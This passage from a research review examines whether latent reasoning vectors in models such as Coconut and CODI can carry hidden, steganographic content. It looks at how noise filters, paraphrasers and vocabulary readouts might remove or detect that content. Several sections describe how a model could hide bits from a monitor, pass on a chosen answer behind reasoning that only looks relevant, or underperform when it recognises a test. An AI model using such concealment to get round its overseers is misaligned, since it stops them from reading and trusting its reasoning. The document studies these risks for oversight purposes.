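Noise has a similar limit, which the mathematician Claude Shannon derived in the 1940s. Suppose a filter adds independent random noise with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution to each of a vector's *d* numbers. The signal power *P* is the average square of the numbers in the vector, and the noise power *N* is the average square of the noise. Each number can then carry at most ½ log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) bits, so the limit for the whole vector is

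*C* = (*d*/2) log₂(1 + *P*/*N*).

The ratio *P*/*N* is the square of the vector's length divided by the square of the noise's length. In the smallest GPT-2, *d* is 768. If the noise is one fifth as long as the vector, *P*/*N* is 25, and the limit is 384 × log₂ 26, or about 1,800 bits. A single GPT-2 token can carry at most 15.6 bits. To lower the limit to that, log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) has to be 15.6/384, or about 0.041, so *P*/*N* has to be about 0.029. The noise would then be about six times as long as the vector.

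| Length of noise relative to the vector | Most bits per vector | Equivalent in GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1,805 | 116 |
| Equal | 384 | 25 |
| Twice | 124 | 8 |
| Six times | 15 | 1 |

The formula also applies to Luo and colleagues' procedure, which standardizes the vectors and then mixes in an equal amount of noise, so *P*/*N* is 1. With 4,096 numbers, each vector could retain up to 2,048 bits. The diffusion model cannot restore information lost to the noise, but it doesn't necessarily remove more.

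All these figures are upper limits that assume an ideal code. To approach them, a model would have to spread its message almost perfectly over all the numbers and then decode it within a few layers. Ordinary training may not produce such a code, in which case the hidden capacity would be much lower.

A very crude code can still survive heavy noise. A model could store a single bit by pointing its vector in one of two opposite directions. Noise six times as long as the vector would spread over 768 dimensions, so typically only about 1/28 of its length would fall along the direction that carries the bit. An ideal decoder would misread the bit about twice in a million attempts. If the model used only a quarter of the signal power for the hidden bit and the rest for its visible task, the decoder would still be right about 99% of the time.

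A filter that limits total content per step also doesn't set a separate, lower limit on hidden content. If it allows 15.6 bits per step, hidden content could use any or all of them. Two bits are enough to pass on the answer to a question with four options. A model could choose option C in its first latent step, pass that choice along, and use the remaining steps for reasoning that only looks relevant. A filter strict enough to block two bits would also block most useful reasoning.

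To measure hidden content separately, researchers could adapt Roger and Greenblatt's test by replacing the paraphraser with the filter and the judge's score with task accuracy. The random bits are unrelated to the task, so every bit the decoder recovers counts as hidden content.

### How much a model can read from one vector

A model may be able to use only a fraction of a vector's nominal capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a frozen language model can recover from a single input vector. For each text, they placed one adjustable vector in front of it and tuned the vector's numbers in up to 5,000 steps to make the model reproduce the text. To count only information from the vector, they measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, so words the model could have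 guessed anyway added little.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Nominal capacity at 16 bits per number | Measured, passages from books | Measured, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 bits | 396 bits | 501 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words, from one vector. Pythia-160M is a better comparison for Coconut because its vectors are the same size as those of the smallest GPT-2. It could use only 3 to 4% of the nominal capacity, but that is still as much information as 25 to 32 freely chosen GPT-2 tokens can carry.

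These results show what models can read from a vector, not what they can write into one. An optimizer outside the model found the vectors, sometimes taking 10 to 20 minutes for one long text, while a latent reasoning model has to produce each vector in one pass. But Kuratov and colleagues did not train the models to read such vectors, and a trained model might recover more.

Noise one fifth as long as a 768-number vector lowers the theoretical limit to 1,805 bits, which is still several times what Pythia-160M could read in the measurements without noise. The formula guarantees that capacity will fall below the measured level only when the noise is about as long as the vector. Less noise may still disrupt a real code, but only experiments can show whether it does.

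Kuratov and colleagues also found that vectors with the same content can differ greatly. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to encode the same 64-token passage several times, starting from different random numbers each time. The resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. In every case they examined, the model made mistakes when given some of the points on a straight line between two vectors for the same passage.

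This result is much less favorable to paraphrasing than Janiak and colleagues' stable regions, though the two studies tested different things. A model can give similar predictions across a wide region without being able to reproduce 64 exact tokens from every point in it. For precise content, at least, a filter cannot rely on averaging the members of a class or moving a vector to the nearest representative. The scattered vectors are also synonyms of a sort, so a model that could choose among them could encode a lot of extra information in its choices.

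A true paraphraser could read the text out of a vector, then search from a fresh random start for a new vector that encodes the same text. Vectors would count as equivalent if they decoded to the same text, and the new vector would not keep the old one's quirks. But Kuratov and colleagues' search is far too slow to run between reasoning steps.

### Measuring hidden content without innocent examples

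Traditional methods for detecting steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking ones) compare a suspicious message with a sample of innocent ones. This is difficult for written reasoning because a researcher must first know which examples are innocent, and harder still for latent vectors, which nobody can inspect by eye. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that needs no innocent sample. They compare how much a message helps two models, a receiver that may be able to decode hidden content and a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability that cannot.

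Both models attempt the same task, first without the message *Z* and then with it. If *U* is a model's score, the information it can use from the message is

*I* = *U*(with *Z*) − *U*(without *Z*).

The steganographic gap is *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel). Dividing by *I*(receiver) gives a normalized gap of 1 − *I*(sentinel)/*I*(receiver). The normalized gap is 0 if the message helps both models equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

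Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading its own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the accuracy of a sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, for a normalized gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had learned none of the code words.

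The researchers then trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning useful to the sentinel, and the receiver could still use it as well as before. A filter for latent vectors could likewise succeed by making hidden content readable instead of deleting it.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure only on text, and vectors complicate the choice of sentinel. A model that reads only text cannot use a vector, so the gap would be close to one even if the vector contained nothing suspicious. Giving the sentinel a translation of the vector into words would be more informative. The gap would then measure how much of the vector's useful content the translation missed.

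The gap also depends on the task. When the researchers scrambled the letters in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers intact, the gap was near zero for finding the answer but large for detecting the model's remarks about being tested. A sentinel that is weaker than the receiver can also create a positive gap when there is no code.

A gap of zero does not prove that a message contains nothing hidden. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, a sender with a secure secret key can hide a message that produces no gap on any of them. They also proved that a hidden message can stay undetected if using it requires a fact missing from the test, such as whether the model is in real use. A receiver that recognizes the test could also do badly on purpose.

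### Two baselines for the cost

The capability lost to a filter is the latent model's accuracy without the filter minus its accuracy with it. This difference measures only the filter's effect, so developers also need to compare the filtered model with a model that reasons in writing, which they can already read and paraphrase. If the filtered model is less accurate, accuracy is not a reason to use it.

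The two comparisons can give very different impressions. Suppose a filter lowered Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 29.1%. The filtered model would be only 5 points worse than the original, but almost 14 points behind written reasoning, which scored 42.9%. On ProsQA, where Coconut led written reasoning by 19.5 points, a filter could lower its accuracy by 19 points and still leave it slightly ahead.

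A small drop in accuracy is also meaningless if the model doesn't need its vectors for the task. On ProsQA, Coconut's curriculum works almost as well without vectors, so a filter that erased every vector might barely lower accuracy after retraining. GSM8K is a better test, because a model trained to answer without reasoning solved only 16.5% of the problems. If a filtered model's score falls to about that level, its vectors are probably no longer contributing much.

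A filter would also have to be fast. Coconut's six vectors save about 0.17 seconds per GSM8K problem compared with written reasoning, so a filter that added more than about 0.03 seconds per vector would cancel the time saved.

How much a filter reduces accuracy depends on whether the model trained with it in place. Adding a filter to a finished model may reduce accuracy a lot simply because the model has never received filtered vectors. Retraining can recover some of the lost accuracy, but the model may also learn a code that survives the filter. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy and hidden capacity on the same model, after any retraining.

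## What the vectors of current models carry

The most drastic filter would replace every latent vector with a fixed one, so that nothing about the question could pass through the vector to the next step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe in effect tried this on Coconut and CODI models. For each of the six latent positions, they averaged the vectors a model produced on a set of held-out questions, then fed the model these averages in place of its own vectors. They wanted to find out whether the models use their vectors at all, but the results also show how performance changes when the vectors carry no information about the question.

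| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on ProntoQA | Change on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | −26.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | −31.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.7% | −5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 56.0% | −25.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The filter did not lower scores on the two logic tasks, so a good score on them is not evidence that a filter preserves reasoning. GSM8K does test this, at least for the three models that lost 25 points or more.

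### Which tasks need the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same thing when they cut latent reasoning short. They inserted the end-of-reasoning marker after zero to five vectors and recorded when the model's answer stopped changing. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 Coconut model gave its final answer with no vectors, whereas a GPT-2 model that reasoned in writing needed 98% of its steps on average. On GSM8K, Coconut needed 69% of its vectors and CODI 54%. With Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, Coconut needed less than a quarter and CODI 38%.

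The result for ProsQA holds across several base models. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) repeated Coconut's training on three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and found that removing all the vectors changed at most 1% of predictions. Models trained from scratch may differ. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the same study found that these models use their vectors to search several branches of a ProsQA puzzle in parallel, while models that start from an ordinary language model do not.

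Hao and colleagues' control run had suggested that Coconut's lead on ProsQA comes mostly from its training. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, depending on markers in the input. All three modes share the same weights and training data. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 Coconut version scored 94.2% both with and without latent reasoning.

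The same experiment makes the vectors look less useful for arithmetic too.

| Three-mode model, GSM8K | Direct answer | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

Only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from its vectors. (An earlier three-mode CODI model on Llama-3.2-1B had gained 4.9 points from them, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe's lost 2.4.) So a model trained only for latent reasoning does badly without its vectors, but one also trained on direct answers can do about as well without them. However, three-mode training lowered the GPT-2 Coconut model's latent score from 33.1% to 22.1%, so it may have weakened the latent reasoning it was meant to measure.

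Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, provide another way to estimate how much the vectors contribute to accuracy. They trained a control model on Coconut's curriculum, but replaced the vectors Coconut feeds back with learned "pause" tokens. The control has the same number of extra positions to compute in, but cannot pass on a hidden state as its next input. On GSM8K, the control scored 26.4% with GPT-2, against 35.7% for Coconut, and 26.8% with Llama-3.2-1B, against 33.2%.

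Feeding vectors back therefore added about 6 to 9 points. A Coconut model that trains with a filter from the start should lose roughly that much at most. For GPT-2, this is far less than the 26 points that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's model lost when it suddenly received averages.

### Swapping vectors between questions

If a vector contains reasoning about a particular question, a model should do worse when it receives vectors from a different question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* on four models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They trained each model to reason with five latent vectors, then tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They randomly swapped latent vectors between questions and, for comparison, did the same with written reasoning.

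Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with its own vectors and 61.0% with another question's. When Zhang and colleagues swapped written reasoning instead, the model's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, compared with at most 3.4 for swapping vectors. They concluded that the vectors are placeholders and that the models do their reasoning elsewhere.

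That conclusion applies better to these models than to latent reasoning in general. The models learned to use vectors on ProntoQA, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found can be solved without them, and that training did not prepare the vectors to help with exam questions. The comparison with text is also a little unfair, because reasoning written for another question probably supports a particular option, and the model may simply choose that option.

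Swapping the vectors changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but hardly changed accuracy, so nearly as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A vector can evidently influence an answer without improving it, and measuring only lost capability would miss that influence.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on Coconut and CODI models trained for arithmetic, with three to eight billion parameters. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers. Transplanting a whole sequence of vectors from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when written reasoning was transplanted.

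Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the vectors as faithful encodings of the reasoning, and the transplants as a successful transfer of a "plan" between problems. Their evidence for the transfer is that 48.3% of transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, which is no better than chance if an answer is equally likely to move either way. Judging by their numbers, the vectors seem to have mattered only a little.

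### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement seems to come from the form of the question. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained GPT-2 Coconut models on two versions of the same GSM8K problems. One version asked for a number, and the other offered two numbers to choose from. At intervals during training, they replaced all the latent vectors with random ones of the same length and counted how many answers changed. As training went on, the count rose in the open-ended version and fell in the two-option version. ProsQA also offers two options, and MMLU is multiple choice.

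A model answering multiple-choice questions may recognise the right option without working out the solution, though Jin and colleagues caution that their two models also differed in other ways. Question format also doesn't explain why Chang and colleagues' models depended so little on their vectors for arithmetic. A larger model may solve more grade-school problems in a single pass. That would fit the small drop for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, but CODI dropped 25 points on the same base model.

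Jin and colleagues also edited ProsQA puzzles so that the other option became correct. A model that reasons through the statements should change its answer. A model with written reasoning did so on 73% of the puzzles it had originally solved, Coconut on 17% and CODI on 4%.

Earlier in its training, Coconut followed 70% of edits. This share fell to 28% as the curriculum replaced the second and third written steps with vectors, while accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 73% to 91%. In a shortened version of the curriculum, training each vector to predict the first token of the concept reached in the step it replaced raised the final share of edits followed from 10% to 30%. How much a model relies on its vectors thus depends on the training method, and better methods may increase that reliance.

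### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

When a model does use its vectors, researchers can try to read them, usually with a vocabulary readout, which lists the tokens that score highest for a given vector.

In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the readout of the first vector has 3 and 10 just below a formatting marker. The second vector's top token is 30. The fourth has 5 and 8 near the top, and the fifth has 40. The number 70 is the top token of a seventh vector, which the model computes but does not feed back. The operation signs don't appear, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found them in any model.

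A search program checked more than a thousand problems this way. It starts from the last step of a known solution and works backwards. For each step, it looks for the result among the ten highest-scoring tokens at some position, and looks at earlier positions for the numbers that produced that result. It counts a solution as found only if it locates every step.

In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the program found the standard solution in 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. With both changes, the other three models reached 65% to 71%. Without numbers from the question, they reached only 8% to 17%, because their vectors mostly show results and not the numbers used to compute those results.

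This makes the test easier than it may sound. If a problem has two steps and its other numbers all come from the question, the program only has to find one intermediate result. To check for chance matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases. But those solutions normally end in a different answer, so they were unlikely to match anyway.

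Longer solutions are harder to recover. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, the success rate fell from 99% with two steps to 38% with five. For CODI on GPT-2, it fell from 85% to 20%.

### Verifying a reading without a known solution

An overseer usually won't have the solution in advance. For that case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a method for guessing what calculation a vector contains and testing the guess by changing the question.

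In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The highest-ranked number in one of the Llama CODI model's vectors is 17. The program lists ways to make 17 from the available numbers, such as 22−5 and 5+22−10, and then edits the question to test them. If Izzy has 6 fewer medals instead, the highest-ranked number should change to 16 if 17 came from 22−5, or to 18 if it came from 5+22−10. It changed to 16. Across three such tests, 22−5 passed all three and 5+22−10 passed only one.

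The researchers applied this to 460 problems in which every number was different and was a single token. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they could assemble a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. The lower figure is more trustworthy because a wrong guess can easily pass one test, as the medal example shows. They found solutions less often when the model had answered wrongly, by up to 62 percentage points, which suggests that a missing solution could serve as a warning that the answer is wrong.

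These tests show that a vector carries information about a calculation, but not that the model uses the vector to reach its answer, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. Aswal and colleagues' results give good reason for caution, because their control model, which never feeds its vectors back, showed correct intermediate results in its readouts more often than CODI did. The control model also reproduced the pattern on ProsQA that Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of parallel search.

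### Overwriting a vector with an average of its kind

Researchers tested the causal role of individual vectors in a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B, using 20 question templates filled with numbers from 1 to 10. In one question, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3+5=8, 8×2=16, 8+16=24. The readout showed the intermediate result 8 at the third of the six vectors and 16 at the fifth.

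The researchers then overwrote one vector at a time with an average over other questions. Accuracy dropped noticeably when they overwrote the third or fifth vector and those questions had different intermediate results, but it did not change when the questions had the same intermediate results. When they changed the fifth vector to stand for a different number, the model gave the answer that followed from the new number in only a minority of cases, but far more often than when they overwrote the vector at random.

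This was an interpretability experiment, but it comes close to putting vectors into a standard form. It grouped vectors by the intermediate results they stand for and replaced each with its group's average. The team template allows at most 190 pairs of intermediate results (19 possible sums times 10 possible multipliers), so an average can convey at most log₂ 190 ≈ 7.6 bits about the numbers in the question. The averages worked as well as the original vectors, each of which has a nominal capacity of 32,768 bits.

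With only one vector overwritten, the model could still have got other information from the remaining five, so a further experiment replaced all six. The researchers first averaged away the specific numbers in the model's internal representation of the question, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original latent vectors restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged vectors with the same intermediate results restored just as much accuracy, while those with different results restored none. On these questions, the vectors seem to have contained little that the model could use apart from the two intermediate results.

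A filter built this way would need the intermediate results in advance. These are easy to get with a template, but on a new problem the model is supposed to work them out. The filter could take them from a readout instead, but then it would lose whatever the readout missed.

### Little hidden content, or tools that miss it

Most of this evidence fits the view that current vectors contain very little hidden reasoning. On logic puzzles the models hardly use the vectors, and on arithmetic the readable numbers account for much of what the vectors do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined correct answers for which their search had failed and found ordinary explanations. In one problem, the model had merged two additions into a single step, 36+46+40=122, which was valid but not on the list of known solutions. In another, it had apparently represented 30% as "30", where the written solution had 30/100.

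A model may never have carried out some of the steps that are missing from its vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained small CODI models on problems that apply the same formula repeatedly, and found that the models mainly store the last one or two intermediate results. Giving the models up to 20 vectors did not reliably make them store more results. In many of these problems, the early results have little effect on the final one, so a model can often skip them and still answer correctly.

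The other view is that the tools find only what corresponds to single words. A readout can show "40", but it has no entry for a number that takes up several tokens or for an idea with no word of its own. Researchers also discard most of the readout. GPT-2's output matrix has far more rows than columns, so the full list of token scores would normally determine the entire vector, but the ten highest-scoring tokens, in order, can convey at most about 156 bits. That is less than half the information Pythia-160M could recover from a vector of the same size in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments. A model could in principle keep "40" at the top of the list and store a message in small differences between the scores further down.

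For three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models, ten tokens accounted for at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. For the fourth, CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, reaching 90% took about 5,000 tokens.

Aswal and colleagues looked for important parts of a vector without assuming that they correspond to words. They calculated which directions most affected the model's prediction error. On GSM8K, removing those directions lowered every model's accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. A filter could therefore probably delete many directions with little loss of accuracy, but any filter based on the model's own behaviour, including this one, would probably keep a code the model already uses.

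Their results on ProsQA show that a model can respond to information in its vectors even if it has not learned to put much there. Removing the sensitive directions from Coconut's vectors did not lower its accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that in arithmetic, one small edit to an early vector, calculated to favour the correct answer, changed 24.1% of answers, more than twice as many as removing all the vectors did.

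On balance, the first view looks right for the GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B models that researchers have studied most closely, at least on arithmetic problems with two or three steps. These results are weak evidence about models with an incentive to conceal information. None of the experiments tested whether the tools could find a planted message, and nothing in the models' training rewarded concealment. Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the readout may fail on models that learn latent reasoning with less influence from text.

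Few tests have used larger models, and their results are less encouraging for the readout. Chang and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters and found that the top token matched the corresponding written step only 38% of the time. They also trained a linear map, a single matrix multiplication, to turn latent vectors into approximations of the hidden states the model has when it reasons in writing. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two, a measure of how closely their directions agree, by 0.61. But a map can improve that score just by learning what all such hidden states have in common, so the increase may be weak evidence about the content of any particular step.

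## Adding noise to the vectors

The simplest filter replaces each latent vector *v* with *v* + *ε* before the next step receives it, where each entry of *ε* is a fresh random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. This makes vectors that differ only slightly hard to tell apart, which erases any message written in those differences. Drawing 768 random numbers for a vector with 768 entries takes almost no time compared with running the model, and nobody has to know what the vector means. However, the noise also disturbs the useful reasoning, and it may do so before it erases a hidden message.

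### Hidden signals in translated images

Researchers first met this problem in image software. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps. It trains one network to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps back into photographs. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which forces the generated maps to look like real maps. Training also penalises any difference between a photograph and the version rebuilt from its map.

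These goals conflict, because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the networks resolved the conflict by hiding the missing detail in the map. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the second network rebuilt the dots precisely. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they saw a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked blank. This code arose from ordinary training on conflicting goals, whereas Roger and Greenblatt taught theirs with 18 stock sentences.

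Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 in the map was too faint to see, but it changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the hidden detail was therefore in fine, faint variation, separate from the map's visible shapes and colours.

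In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) added faint noise to each translated picture during training, before the second network received it, so that a fragile code no longer helped to rebuild the original. They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original and its reconstruction and predicts which is fake. In one test, they translated pictures of one computer-generated person into pictures of another.

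| Training method | Translation error | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With guess discriminator | 23.6 | 2.4 |

Here, the noise lowered the translation error by about a third. A network that can hide detail can translate an image badly and still reconstruct the original. In another test, ordinary CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. Chu and colleagues had suggested that networks unable to hide information might learn more meaningful translations.

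The drop in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the networks stopped hiding information or that they learned a code more robust to noise. Bashkirova and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure how much information was hidden in a picture.

Another defence removes noise instead of adding it. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoiser between the two networks, which reduced the hidden information. The denoiser works because the hidden signal is faint and fine-grained, like noise, as Utz (2023) explains in *Focus on Content not Noise*. The problem has persisted despite both defences, and Wu (2024), in *StegoGAN*, still described hiding information as a known tendency of CycleGAN-based methods.

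The signal was so faint because a strong one would have made the maps look wrong, which the discriminators penalised. Coconut's training has no discriminator or other penalty for odd-looking vectors. If a latent reasoning model trained this way learned a hidden code, the code would not have to be faint, so weak noise might not remove it.

### Measuring the strength of the noise

Studies of latent reasoning report the strength of their noise in different ways. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) and *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) give an absolute figure, the standard deviation *σ* of each random number. Noise made of *d* such numbers has a length of about *σ*√*d*. If *σ* = 1 and *d* = 768, the length is about 28, which would swamp a vector of length 5 but hardly affect one of length 500.

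Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, divide the length of the noise by the length of the vector, which is easier to compare between models. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, pass on *r* × noise + (1 − *r*) × vector, which weakens the vector as it adds the noise. If both start out equally long, *r* = 0.2 makes the noise a quarter as long as what remains of the vector, and *r* = 0.6 makes it one and a half times as long. Wang and colleagues do not state how long their noise was.

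| Study | Model | Strength of noise | Where the noise goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Coconut, GPT-2 | Mixing ratio | Latent vectors |
| Jerge and Evans | Five ordinary language models | Relative to vector length | First vector only |
| Tu and colleagues | Their own, based on Qwen3-8B | Absolute | All 64 vectors, once the model has produced them |
| Zou and colleagues | Coconut, GPT-2 | Absolute | Every latent step |

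A noise level of 0.2 therefore means something different in each study. Even noise measured relative to vector length can mislead if all of a model's vectors share a large common part, which adds to their length but carries no information. Noise that is small relative to the whole vector may then be large compared with the differences between vectors.

None of the four studies tested whether noise removes hidden content. Their aims were to improve accuracy, to tell when a model is unsure, or to explain how latent reasoning behaves. They measured how much the noise reduces a model's capability.

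### How much noise Coconut tolerates

Wang and colleagues wanted several different answers to each GSM8K problem, but Coconut's latent steps involve no randomness. They therefore left dropout on while the model produced its six vectors. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero, and developers normally use it only in training. The main score, Pass@5, is the share of problems for which at least one of five answers is correct. Dividing the average number of correct answers per problem by five gives the accuracy of a single answer.

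| Mixing ratio | Pass@5 | Accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 38.7% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 34.8% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 20.3% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 6% |

A noise ratio of 0.2 barely reduced accuracy, which fell most steeply between 0.4 and 0.6. With pure noise, a single answer was right 6% of the time, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues' model scored when trained to answer directly. So part of the loss probably comes from giving the model random vectors, which it had never received before, and not only from the missing information.

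At a ratio of 0.2, the most common of the five answers changed on about 24% of problems, although accuracy stayed nearly the same. Dropout would have changed some of these answers anyway.

Wang and colleagues attribute Coconut's tolerance of noise to the fact that its vectors vary mainly along a few directions. The vectors score about 0.013 on a scale where 1 means equal variation in all directions. The noise is spread evenly across all directions, so most of it falls along the others, where it does little harm.

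This would help a filter, because noise first erases content in directions where the vectors vary little. Suppose all the variation were spread evenly over 10 of the 768 directions. Noise with the same total strength as the variation would then limit each vector to about 31 bits, compared with 384 bits if the variation were spread over all 768. But 31 bits is still as much information as two freely chosen GPT-2 tokens can carry, and it would be in the directions where the vectors vary most, which noise damages least.

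### Noise in models without latent training

Jerge and Evans used ordinary language models that had not been trained for latent reasoning. They fed the final hidden state back for up to eight steps, as Coconut does, and then let the model write its answer. One model, gpt-oss-20B, produced nonsense this way, so they fed back the state from its first layer instead. They added noise once, to the first hidden state, and tested strengths from zero to 50 times the length of the vector.

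At a relative noise strength of 0.2, accuracy stayed within 2 to 5% of its level without noise. At higher strengths, it fell steeply and then levelled off near chance. The pattern was similar in all five models.

We can learn little from these results about how noise affects latent reasoning, because the models could still reason in text afterwards. In one published example, a model receives noise and then writes out a whole calculation about popcorn, so the vectors may have contributed nothing to the answer. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% without latent steps and 72.0% with latent steps and noise of 0.2. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The 71.0% is 639 correct answers out of 900, but the table lists 1,000 questions.

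The method was meant to run five noisy copies and check whether they agree. A majority vote raised Qwen's accuracy to 78.2% at a noise level of 0.2 and 77.8% at 0.5. Voting could therefore restore some of the capability lost to a noise filter. It would also help preserve a hidden message that influences the answer, because each copy starts from the same vector with different noise, and the vote averages the noise out.

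Noise of 0.2 would in any case guarantee very little, because the theoretical limit at that strength is well above the amount of information Kuratov and colleagues' models could read from a vector.

### A model that withstands very strong noise

Tu and colleagues built a latent reasoning model on Qwen3-8B using a normalizing flow, a network that uses reversible steps to turn simple random numbers into samples from a more complicated distribution. Unlike Coconut, the model draws each latent vector at random from a distribution that it computes from the question and the earlier vectors. After drawing 64 vectors, it writes a program.

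To test the model's robustness, the researchers let it produce all 64 vectors, added noise to them, and had it write the program from the noisy vectors. At the strongest noise setting, *σ* = 3.0, the average cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors was 0.116, which means they were almost at right angles. Yet the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. That is a drop of about four problems, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlapped.

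If the noise was independent of the vector, the cosine of 0.116 implies that the noise was about 8.6 times as long as the vector, because noise *k* times as long gives a cosine of about 1/√(1 + *k*²). With that much noise, each thousand numbers can carry at most about 10 bits. Of the results on noise in latent vectors, this one looks the most promising for a filter.

With no noise, 97% of the programs matched exactly on a repeated run, but only 28% did at the strongest noise setting. The test result, pass or fail, stayed the same in 89% of cases. Tu and colleagues conclude that the vectors determine which solution the model writes, not whether it can solve the problem. If they are right, the noise came close to paraphrasing the programs, since it changed their form but mostly preserved their function.

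Another possible explanation is that the model can solve most HumanEval problems without its vectors, so its score would stay high even if the noise destroyed nearly everything in them. Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% before any further training and 84.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, slightly more than the latent model scored under the strongest noise. A better test would use MBPP, another set of programming problems, on which the latent model scored 83.9% and the ordinary fine-tuned model only 63.3%.

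The experiment also did not test the hardest part of working with a filter, which is producing later vectors from earlier ones that the filter has changed. It added noise only after the model had produced the last vector.

### Errors that vanish and errors that build up

Zou and colleagues analyze mathematically what happens when noise enters at every step. In written reasoning, a disturbance to the final hidden state disappears unless it changes the choice of token. Their first theorem shows that if no disturbance along the chain changes which token scores highest, the whole noisy chain is identical to the clean one.

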